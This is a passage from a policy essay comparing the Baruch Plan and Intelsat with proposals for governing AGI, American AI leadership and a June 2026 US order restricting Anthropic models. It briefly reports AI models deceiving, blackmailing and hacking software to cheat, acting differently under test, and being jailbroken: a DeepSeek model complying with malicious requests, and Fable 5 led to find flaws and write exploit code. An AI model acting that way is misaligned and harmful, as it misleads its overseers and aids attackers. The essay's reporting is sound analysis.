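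Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a plan that put disarmament before checks on compliance. Under Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), every country would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Only the United States had any. Governments would then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would remain. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, doubted that a promise alone would hold. He pointed out that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major powers had kept researching these weapons and held large stocks of them during the recent war (Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*).

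In August Gromyko complained that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or go without a treaty, as the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported. His criticism of Baruch's manner was fair, but his own government had not compromised either. It changed its language in the autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. Their cables appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union kept its veto.

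The UN commission approved Baruch's recommendations at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. They went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them, and talks continued into 1948 without result. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost five years after Bush and Conant's forecast.

### Britain and Canada lose access

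While Baruch was offering to share atomic energy with the world, Congress forbade officials to share it with the allies who had helped develop it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act put the American programme under a civilian commission and barred that commission from giving other countries, including Britain and Canada, information about making atomic weapons or the material for them. Anyone who passed on such secrets to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

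British scientists worked out in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade the Americans to build one. About two dozen members of a British team later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. Canada refined uranium for the project and hosted a joint research laboratory. At Quebec in 1943, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against third parties, or tell them about it, without the other's consent. In 1944 they agreed to keep collaborating after the war until both decided to stop. Few members of Congress knew of these agreements, and after Roosevelt's death American officials could not find his copy of the 1944 one.

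Congress had reasons to worry about how well its allies kept secrets. In March 1946 British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the bomb in 1945, before the new law passed, though the Americans did not discover this for years. Because of the law, British ministers decided they needed their own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress relaxed the restrictions in 1954 and again in 1958. American allies had a similar experience in June 2026, when Washington cut foreigners off from some American AI models.

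The act badly damaged Truman's claim of trusteeship. He had named the United States, Britain and Canada as keepers of the secret, and within a year the United States had shut out the other two. Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and uranium to the project, so they could hardly owe the United States anything for it. The Soviet government also had reason to notice how easily Congress had overridden a president's promise. Baruch had told the UN that American disarmament would be "subject of course to our constitutional processes," which meant that Congress could break that promise too.

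### Was the offer sincere?

Several historians doubt that Truman's government wanted its plan to succeed. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), describes American policy as an attempt to benefit from its atomic monopoly while it lasted, partly by buying up the world's uranium. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that the exposure of Soviet spying in early 1946 turned Washington against real sharing. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm themselves. An article by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes him as unwilling to give up the stockpile without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build bombs. The American navy tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July.

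None of this proves the offer was a sham. The United States had only about nine bombs in the summer of 1946 and was rapidly sending its soldiers home, while a large Soviet army remained in Europe. A government in that position could honestly want international control and still refuse to disarm first. Baruch may also have been sincere in making a proposal he expected the Soviets to reject.

The evidence about Soviet intentions is stronger. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. According to the US Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the Americans stopped making bombs. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that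 Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. This leaves open how Stalin would have responded to an American president who was ready to give up the bomb.

Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), concluded that neither government was willing to take the risks that agreement required. The timetable illustrates those risks. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own project and opened its mines to foreign surveyors near the beginning of the transition, and the United States would have disposed of its bombs near the end. If a five-year transition had collapsed in its third year, the Americans would still have had their bombs, and the Soviets would have lost three years of work on their own.

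Gromyko's plan put more of the risk on the United States, which would have had no bombs after three months, while a secret Soviet project could have succeeded by 1949. But the Americans would have kept their plants and experts, and Baruch estimated that even a country that had to seize a working plant could make a bomb within twelve months. The United States could therefore have recovered from a Soviet betrayal faster than the Soviet Union could have from an American one. Still, a year without bombs would have frightened Western Europe because the Soviet army was so close.

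A fairer timetable might have had both sides give something up at each stage. For example, the United States might have stopped production when the Soviets admitted surveyors, and put its bombs under joint guard when they closed their laboratories. Stalin would probably have refused that too, because foreign surveyors would have seen far more of his country than he wanted. Since Baruch never offered such terms, his plan's failure is weak evidence that no agreement was possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a narrower lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

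### Satellites for everyone

The United States was more successful with communications satellites, as William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a worldwide satellite system. The Americans were already ahead in communications satellites, and a system that served poor countries would spread American influence there before the Soviets could spread theirs.

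The telephone company AT&T could have built a satellite network sooner. It planned to use medium-altitude satellites, which moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations to track them, and most of its customers were in the United States and Europe. The American government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, which the military also wanted. Poor countries therefore got a more useful network than the market would probably have given them, and American rivalry with the Soviet Union was a major reason.

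In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors chosen by the president, to build a satellite communications system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements for the organisation soon known as Intelsat. Members put up capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to the technical information, and the right to own their ground stations. Companies from member countries could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality. COMSAT managed the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

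Members voted in proportion to their expected use, which the negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Counting calls between the American mainland and places such as Hawaii raised the American share to about 61 percent. New members could together receive no more than 17 percent of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall only to 83 percent of 61, or a little over half. Forethought gives the starting figure as 60.1 percent, but that could have fallen to 49.9, which does not fit the majority the United States had secured.

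Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, instead of just a majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 percent if the Europeans had not agreed within sixty days. The United States could then pass its plan with the votes of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could only delay it. The allies could never pass anything against American wishes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

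The Europeans accepted these terms because they had no rockets or satellites to match the American ones. They also obtained a promise that every member would help shape permanent agreements, to be negotiated within a few years. Both sides expected the American lead to have narrowed by then. The United States in effect gained control over the early decisions, including the choice of orbit, by promising to accept less control later.

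The United States kept the promise, and talks began in Washington in February 1969. A compromise proposed by Japan and Australia helped to settle them, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. Each government had one vote in a new assembly, though a smaller board, with votes based on use, continued to run the business. COMSAT stopped managing the system after a transition that ended in 1979. Members could also set up regional systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out, if they followed an agreed procedure.

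American officials had given up some control reluctantly. They had hoped to keep the ban on regional systems, and from 1965 the government refused to launch communications satellites that competed with Intelsat. When France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, the United States insisted that they use the satellite only for experiments. By then European governments were developing their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Ariane, like the British bomb, shows that refusing to share a technology can encourage allies to build a substitute.

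The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat in its early years. Most of its long-distance calls were domestic, so votes based on international traffic would have given it almost no influence over a system that an American company managed. The United States had also kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviets would delay them and partly because poorer countries were likely to demand one vote each. The Soviet Union had its own satellites from 1965, so it did not need American ones. In 1968 it proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with equal votes for every member. It founded Intersputnik with its allies in 1971, but the organisation stayed small.

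### What made one offer easier to accept

Intelsat's members soon received the good itself. A European government that joined in 1964 could expect telephone circuits across the Atlantic within a few years, and the technical knowledge behind them. Baruch offered the Soviet Union a part in peaceful atomic power, which hardly existed yet, and safety from American bombs at the end of a process with no fixed date. In return, the Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own bomb program at the start.

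Intelsat's members also risked much less by losing a vote. A European government might lose a contract, whereas a Soviet government outvoted on punishment under the Baruch Plan might have faced a war. Baruch could not have solved this by copying Intelsat's voting rules, since no great power has ever let others decide by majority whether to use force against it. A dissatisfied member of Intelsat could also leave on three months' notice and go back to undersea cables. Baruch mentioned no right to withdraw from his Authority, and a country that took back its uranium mines would have looked as if it were preparing to build a bomb.

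The greatest difference between the two offers was in who had to agree. Satellite communication was a club good, so Intelsat could operate with friendly countries alone, without the Soviet Union. Atomic control was a weakest-link good, because one large country outside the system could make bombs and endanger everyone else, so the Baruch Plan needed the United States' main rival to join. We therefore can't infer much from Intelsat's success about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan.

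Intelsat nevertheless gave the United States its allies' negotiated consent, which American leadership has often lacked elsewhere. For nine years the allies accepted American control over a system they all used, under written terms they had negotiated, and then they negotiated a reduction in that control. This is close to the restraint that Ikenberry thought a leading state should accept. American authority under those agreements extended only to the satellites. France, for example, withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 but stayed in Intelsat.

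### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Other writers more often compare an AGI project to the Manhattan Project or CERN, but MacAskill and Hadshar think AGI will mainly have commercial uses, as satellites did. A few allies could quickly reach an early agreement, and weighted votes could make it acceptable to Washington. The allies would also have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964, because the Dutch company ASML is still the only supplier of some machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips.

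MacAskill worked out the details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Outside the project, they would ban large training runs, the computing jobs that produce frontier models. The United States would own 52 percent, the other founders together 15 percent, and countries that kept to the rules 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

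Votes would follow ownership, so the United States, with 52 percent of the shares, could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Without the second condition, the United States might be able to make even these decisions alone, because companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent open to them, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 percent of those, just over two-thirds. It would still need five other founders to agree. MacAskill leaves that condition out of the draft treaty at the end of his proposal, perhaps by oversight.

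He also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted files that make up a finished model, so that nobody could run it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Intelsat had no such safeguards, and its members could rely on written promises because a broken one would have cost them money without threatening their independence.

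The proposal treats outsiders more as the Baruch Plan did than as Intelsat did. The Soviet Union could ignore Intelsat without losing much, but a country that stayed out of MacAskill's project would have to stop training frontier models or lose all AI-related trade. China could join, though not as a founder, and would then need approval for its largest training runs from an organisation in which the United States held most of the votes. The Chinese government might well see this as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as a request to stop first and trust the leader afterwards. But MacAskill offers outsiders more than Baruch did, including cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty.

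MacAskill concedes that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. He thinks his specifics are almost certainly wrong, and he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. In the earlier paper, he and Hadshar did not claim that governments should build AGI together. They also noted that AGI would have far greater military importance than satellites, which would make the United States less willing to share it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that people around the world buy shares in private AI companies working under government rules. Advocates of this model consider it more practical than copying Intelsat if AGI is close, but foreign shareholders would still depend on the government that wrote the rules.

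The hardest part of Intelsat to copy may be the second negotiation. MacAskill's draft makes the first agreement temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. In 1964 the Europeans could count on a better deal later because everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. If AGI made the country that controlled it much stronger than its partners, they would have less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first. The shutdown switches might preserve some of their influence, but only until the United States could build enough data centres without them.

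## The argument that the United States should stabilize AI for everyone

MacAskill's project would give American allies a say in the biggest decisions about advanced AI from the start. Other writers doubt there is time to negotiate anything like it. They want the United States to get well ahead of its rivals, use the lead to make AI safe, and settle terms with the rest of the world afterwards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, to give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much more advanced weapons destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He called hopes for a safety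 treaty fanciful, because a government that secretly broke one might gain a lead that nobody could close. He concluded that the United States had to lead and "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world." Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting those norms.

That October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from authoritarian governments. In a passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he argued that democracies should decide how powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people. Amodei called this strategy an entente. The physicist Max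 Tegmark wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately called it "hegemony."

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes the coalition more fully. Its members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. They would try to make joining increasingly attractive and staying outside increasingly unattractive. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei writes. This plan is gentler than Aschenbrenner's because it relies on inducements and withholding goods rather than on enforcement.

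The idea has at least partial support in Washington. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) credits many members of Congress with championing controls on chip exports, and reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Amodei praises two other bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step toward tighter export controls. But a member of Congress can vote for such bills simply to protect American companies. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, so its figures need checking against other sources.

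*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) comes closest to using the language of stability. It recommends that a national project develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" with which the United States could "stabilize the geostrategic environment." The published text replaces most of the details with asterisks, so foreign readers cannot tell what the United States would deny them.

### What the government says it wants

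The Trump administration has mostly claimed to lead on behalf of Americans. In the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, it wrote that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" and that victory would bring prosperity and security "for the American people." In the plan's introduction, which CNAS's experts annotate in *Noteworthy* (2025), it predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. An executive order that December, available in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, linked AI leadership to American "dominance across many domains." In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) again named the American people as the beneficiaries.

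Other countries appear in these documents mainly as customers and allies. The plan's full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), offers American hardware, models and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance." If allies sold China goods that the United States would not, they could face secondary tariffs or a rule that extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The administration also wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment." Like Miran's complaint about China, this treats the benefit as a club good. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), exports would strengthen ties with allies and "maintain technological dominance."

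Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came closer to speaking for humanity at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that Americans wanted to share their AI "to the benefit of all mankind," and announced loans and volunteers to help poorer countries adopt it. But he was talking about prosperity. He complained that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" held back competition and isolated developing countries. He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," because governance "must be local."

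Despite this rejection, the United States joined 91 countries and international organizations in signing the summit's Delhi Declaration, after refusing to sign the statement from the previous year's summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The administration has been firmer about not working with China, its main rival. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned the idea down in October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Around the same time, he announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of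 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Those who argue that the United States should stabilize AI for everyone therefore want it to take on a role that its government has not accepted. Kratsios's principle that governance must be local would also count against this role. Under that principle, Brazil would set its own rules for AI, and it is hard to see how the United States could enforce safety norms there.

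### The argument in five steps

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei sets out the argument as a chain, but it needs something like the following:

1. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a global public good.
2. The strongest actor can supply it.
3. Only the United States is strong enough.
4. The American record shows that it would supply this safety for everyone.
5. The United States may therefore act for everyone.

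### Safety and supremacy

Safety from a catastrophe fits the definition of a global public good. If nobody uses AI to design and release a plague, people in every country benefit, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's.

However, the coalition's supporters combine safety with benefits that are not public goods. Chips and medical advances shared among members are club goods, and Amodei wants outsiders to notice what they are missing. A military lead is not even a club good from the world's point of view, because an American advantage over China means that China is weaker. Amodei would answer that the lead protects Chinese people too. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that AI could let a government watch and control its citizens without human enforcers who might refuse, and that Chinese people would suffer most because they have no voice in what their government does.

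The reply resembles the British case for freeing captives at sea, who obviously wanted to be freed. But a woman in Chengdu may dislike the Communist Party's surveillance and still not want a foreign army to be able to defeat her country at will. Her likely wishes are a reason to help her avoid surveillance, but they are little evidence of whether she would welcome American supremacy.

### Best-shot or weakest-link?

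The strongest actor can supply some parts of safety but not others. Repairing software is close to a best-shot good. When Anthropic gave selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Everyone who uses Firefox gets those repairs, including people in China. Published research on how to control AI systems works similarly, because one good method can help every developer.

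Preventing misuse is closer to a weakest-link good. Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of their built-in safeguards. Anthropic reports that only three of the thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Using a common trick for getting around safeguards, American government testers got one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models they tested.

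Suppose that ten developers, five of them American, each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of releasing a model that causes a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18 percent a year. If the American companies became perfectly safe, it would fall to about 10 percent. That is a large benefit to the world, but more than half of the risk would remain however careful the Americans were.

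In the Action Plan, the US administration encouraged companies to release open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards. Hospitals and governments can use such models without sending private data to an outside company, and academics can study them properly. But by promoting them, the United States has become partly responsible, along with China, for the weak links in AI safety.

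The American lead does add one service that fits the best-shot label well. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in American models, as the administration noted in the plan, so people elsewhere get some warning. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far the best downloadable models trailed the leaders at hacking. If a closed model can find a flaw in a hospital's software today, defenders have about half a year to repair it before anyone can download a model as good at attacking it. The warning is useful only if the closed model's owner shares what the model finds and defenders can fix it. Amodei notes that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, so the same half-year would help much less against a new virus.

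Some parts of safety depend on everyone's restraint, and for those the United States would have to persuade or compel other developers. Aschenbrenner accepts this, which is why he writes about enforcement. Unlike the repair of Firefox, which required nothing from other countries, his plan works only if they obey.

### How large is the American lead?

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects that the chips made by Huawei, China's main supplier, will have 4 percent of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, if Washington tightened its restrictions, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

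The American lead in models is much smaller. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates "necessarily uncertain." Laboratories in both countries may have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

Anthropic attributes the difference between America's lead in chips and its smaller lead in models to chip smuggling, distillation, and Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. It expects the lead in models to grow if Washington stops these practices. When Anthropic wrote, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry that a lack of computing power will put them further behind. Export controls may therefore be able to widen the lead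 in models beyond its present size, though Chinese engineers have kept up better than one would expect from the chip figures alone.

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the United States could slow down without falling behind. His example was a six-month pause at a critical moment to check that a new system was safe. Such a pause would put the United States three months behind if its lead were three months, but still eighteen months ahead if its lead were two years. Anthropic's goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough for such a pause.

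A longer lead would not guarantee the pause either, because several competing American companies would hold it, and any that stopped for six months would first lose ground to the others. Without a common law, they could use the whole lead to develop AI faster. Amodei therefore wants a shared legal framework for companies in democracies, alongside the chip controls that hold autocracies back.

### Can only the United States do it?

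American strength in AI depends on other countries. In a discussion recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby called complete independence a "crazy objective," because even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. Anthropic also credits firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with helping build the lead in chips. The United States has since drawn several suppliers into Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains.

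The controls the argument relies on therefore depend on several countries. If the Dutch government let ASML sell its best machines to China, American export law might not be enough to preserve the lead. The Netherlands is as indispensable to these controls as Somalia was to ending smallpox, and it deserves a share in decisions more than a threat of secondary tariffs. A coalition could still need American leadership, but its members would have reason to ask for votes, as Intelsat's members did.

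China might also help to supply AI safety if it and the United States feared the same disaster. Aschenbrenner rules this out for a serious reason. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, cheating on an agreement would be far more tempting than it was in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree in the 1980s to cut their nuclear weapons because each would still have thousands, so a side that hid a few hundred warheads would have gained very little.

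But his own model for enforcing safety norms, the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is a poor example of one country acting alone. He calls it the only proven path and holds that American military power ultimately supports it. Its central treaty, signed in 1968, grew out of identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted the year before. By then the American monopoly was long over, and each country had thousands of warheads. The two rivals enforced the rules on others because neither wanted more nuclear states.

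### The danger from the provider

American companies build most of the AI systems that the United States would be protecting the world from, and they cannot yet fully control them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that developers have seen AI models deceive, blackmail and cheat by hacking software. He calls training a model to follow instructions "more an art than a science." Some of this misbehaviour appeared in tests of Anthropic's own models. Testing might miss other problems, because a model can behave differently in different circumstances.

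A company that publishes such findings helps others avoid the same problems, but these arose at a company that campaigns for safety. The American administration also acknowledges the difficulty, conceding in the Action Plan that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. On national defence, *America's Superintelligence Project* says that a denial capability "is useless if it behaves unpredictably." A powerful system that misbehaved on a military network could start the crisis it was supposed to prevent.

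There is some evidence that American companies will put safety ahead of sales. That April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. Amodei writes that some companies have said they will bear real commercial costs to stop their models from helping bioterrorists. These examples are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, since a less careful company could choose differently.

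Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against American interests, whatever one thinks of China, because nobody can win a race to build AI that nobody can control. Amodei considers stopping untenable because authoritarian governments would continue if democracies stopped. He thinks denying them chips for a few years would give democracies time to build more carefully. Whether democracies would use the time that way depends largely on the US government. In January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had mostly rejected even modest safety rules. In his later essay he saw some movement toward a larger role for government, though he wanted much more.

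The same difficulty affects the claim that the United States would act for everyone. An essay in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while offering more power to an American government that had just invaded another country. The essay's tone is harsh, but elections do give American leaders more reason to protect voters in Ohio than people in Caracas. Amodei ranks democracies as the second most worrying potential abusers of AI, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies as the fourth. Aschenbrenner expects that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. He trusts the American founders' system of divided power to prevent this, but that system gives no power to people abroad.

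American AI policy has also been unpredictable for allies, most of all in June 2026, when an order cut foreigners off from some American models. As in the Persian Gulf, a provider that helps create a danger has a stronger duty to contain it, and others owe it less gratitude or obedience for doing so.

### From supplying safety to enforcing it

Suppose all of this turned out well, with careful American companies and a lead of two years. The United States would be permitted, without asking anyone, to hold back its own models, refuse to sell its own chips, publish safety research and repair the world's software. But to enforce safety norms on a laboratory in Bangalore or Hangzhou, it would need authority over people who had not given it any. Raz's argument from competence might justify following American advice on how to test a model, if American testers were clearly better at it. It would hardly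 justify letting the United States decide who may build advanced AI, because the United States would be judging its own competitors.

Enforcement could also provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if the United States tried to win a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would expect it either to lose control of the system or to be able to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes would threaten a rival's survival and give it a strong reason to stop the project. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the computers that train the model, then bomb data centres if these failed. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff Mutual Assured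 AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought governments should try to keep it stable instead of racing to escape it.

Aschenbrenner had already conceded much of the point. He wrote that a country with superintelligence could probably destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy used them, and that rivals would have a big incentive to disable its computers while they still could. The claim that others must not interfere is strong against a gang that steals a model to make a weapon, but much weaker against a government that stands to lose its only defence. That government could object, just as Senegal could object to a mission that might drop an asteroid on it.

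Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* reply that sabotage may not work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation raised such doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country can copy a model to many sites and rebuild a damaged data centre. There is also no obvious moment to strike, because progress often comes from better methods that spies may not notice. In the Cold War, by contrast, each side could count the other's missiles and threatened to retaliate rather than strike first. If these critics are right, rivals have less power to prevent an American monopoly. But governments can still start a war by attempting sabotage that they wrongly expect to succeed.

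Aschenbrenner's remedy is to offer China a deal, and an example with invented numbers shows why its terms would matter. Suppose Chinese leaders expect an American monopoly to do their country 100 units of harm. Sabotage has an even chance of preventing the monopoly, but retaliation would do 30 units of harm whether or not the sabotage works. The expected harm from attacking is 30 plus half of 100, or 80, so attacking looks better than waiting. Now suppose they believe an American guarantee of non-interference, and so expect only 50 units of harm from a monopoly. The expected harm from attacking would then be 30 plus half of 50, or 55, so waiting would be slightly better.

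But they would have to believe the guarantee, and a country with complete military dominance could break it without fear of the consequences. Ikenberry proposed that a leading state bind itself through institutions, but American governments have since left several of them. A Chinese leader would want a safeguard that still worked if a future president changed his mind, such as inspectors in American data centres or shared control of the largest ones. The United States would have to grant it before its lead became decisive, while China could still respond if the United States broke its word.

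## The June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from American AI models

Foreign governments learned in June 2026 how quickly the United States could cut them off from its AI. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two most capable models without a licence, and the company shut both down worldwide that night. The order lasted eighteen days. It applied to allies as well as rivals, and American officials defended it partly as protecting those allies.

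### Access for a chosen few

Anthropic had been choosing who could use its best model since April, when it gave about fifty organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. The company wanted defenders to use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme began with American participants only, and Kerry (2026), a former acting commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats complained to him about this.

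Anthropic soon tried to widen the group. In mid-April it planned to offer the model to British banks within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the administration objected two weeks later, on grounds of security and computing capacity, to a plan to add about seventy companies. The European Union's cybersecurity agency reached an agreement on access only in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The agreement seems not to have lasted, because a month later the European Commission still hoped to get the model.

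Access to Mythos was a club good, though some of the repairs it made possible, such as those to Firefox, were public goods. But a Polish hospital's own records system would get no repairs unless someone with access to the model examined it. Exclusion therefore mattered most to organizations whose software nobody inside the club used.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse, to the general public. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

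The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). The day before Sacks wrote this, Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

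Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, with no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for every customer.

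An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Another reason may have been that the White House suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

### Who could use the models afterwards

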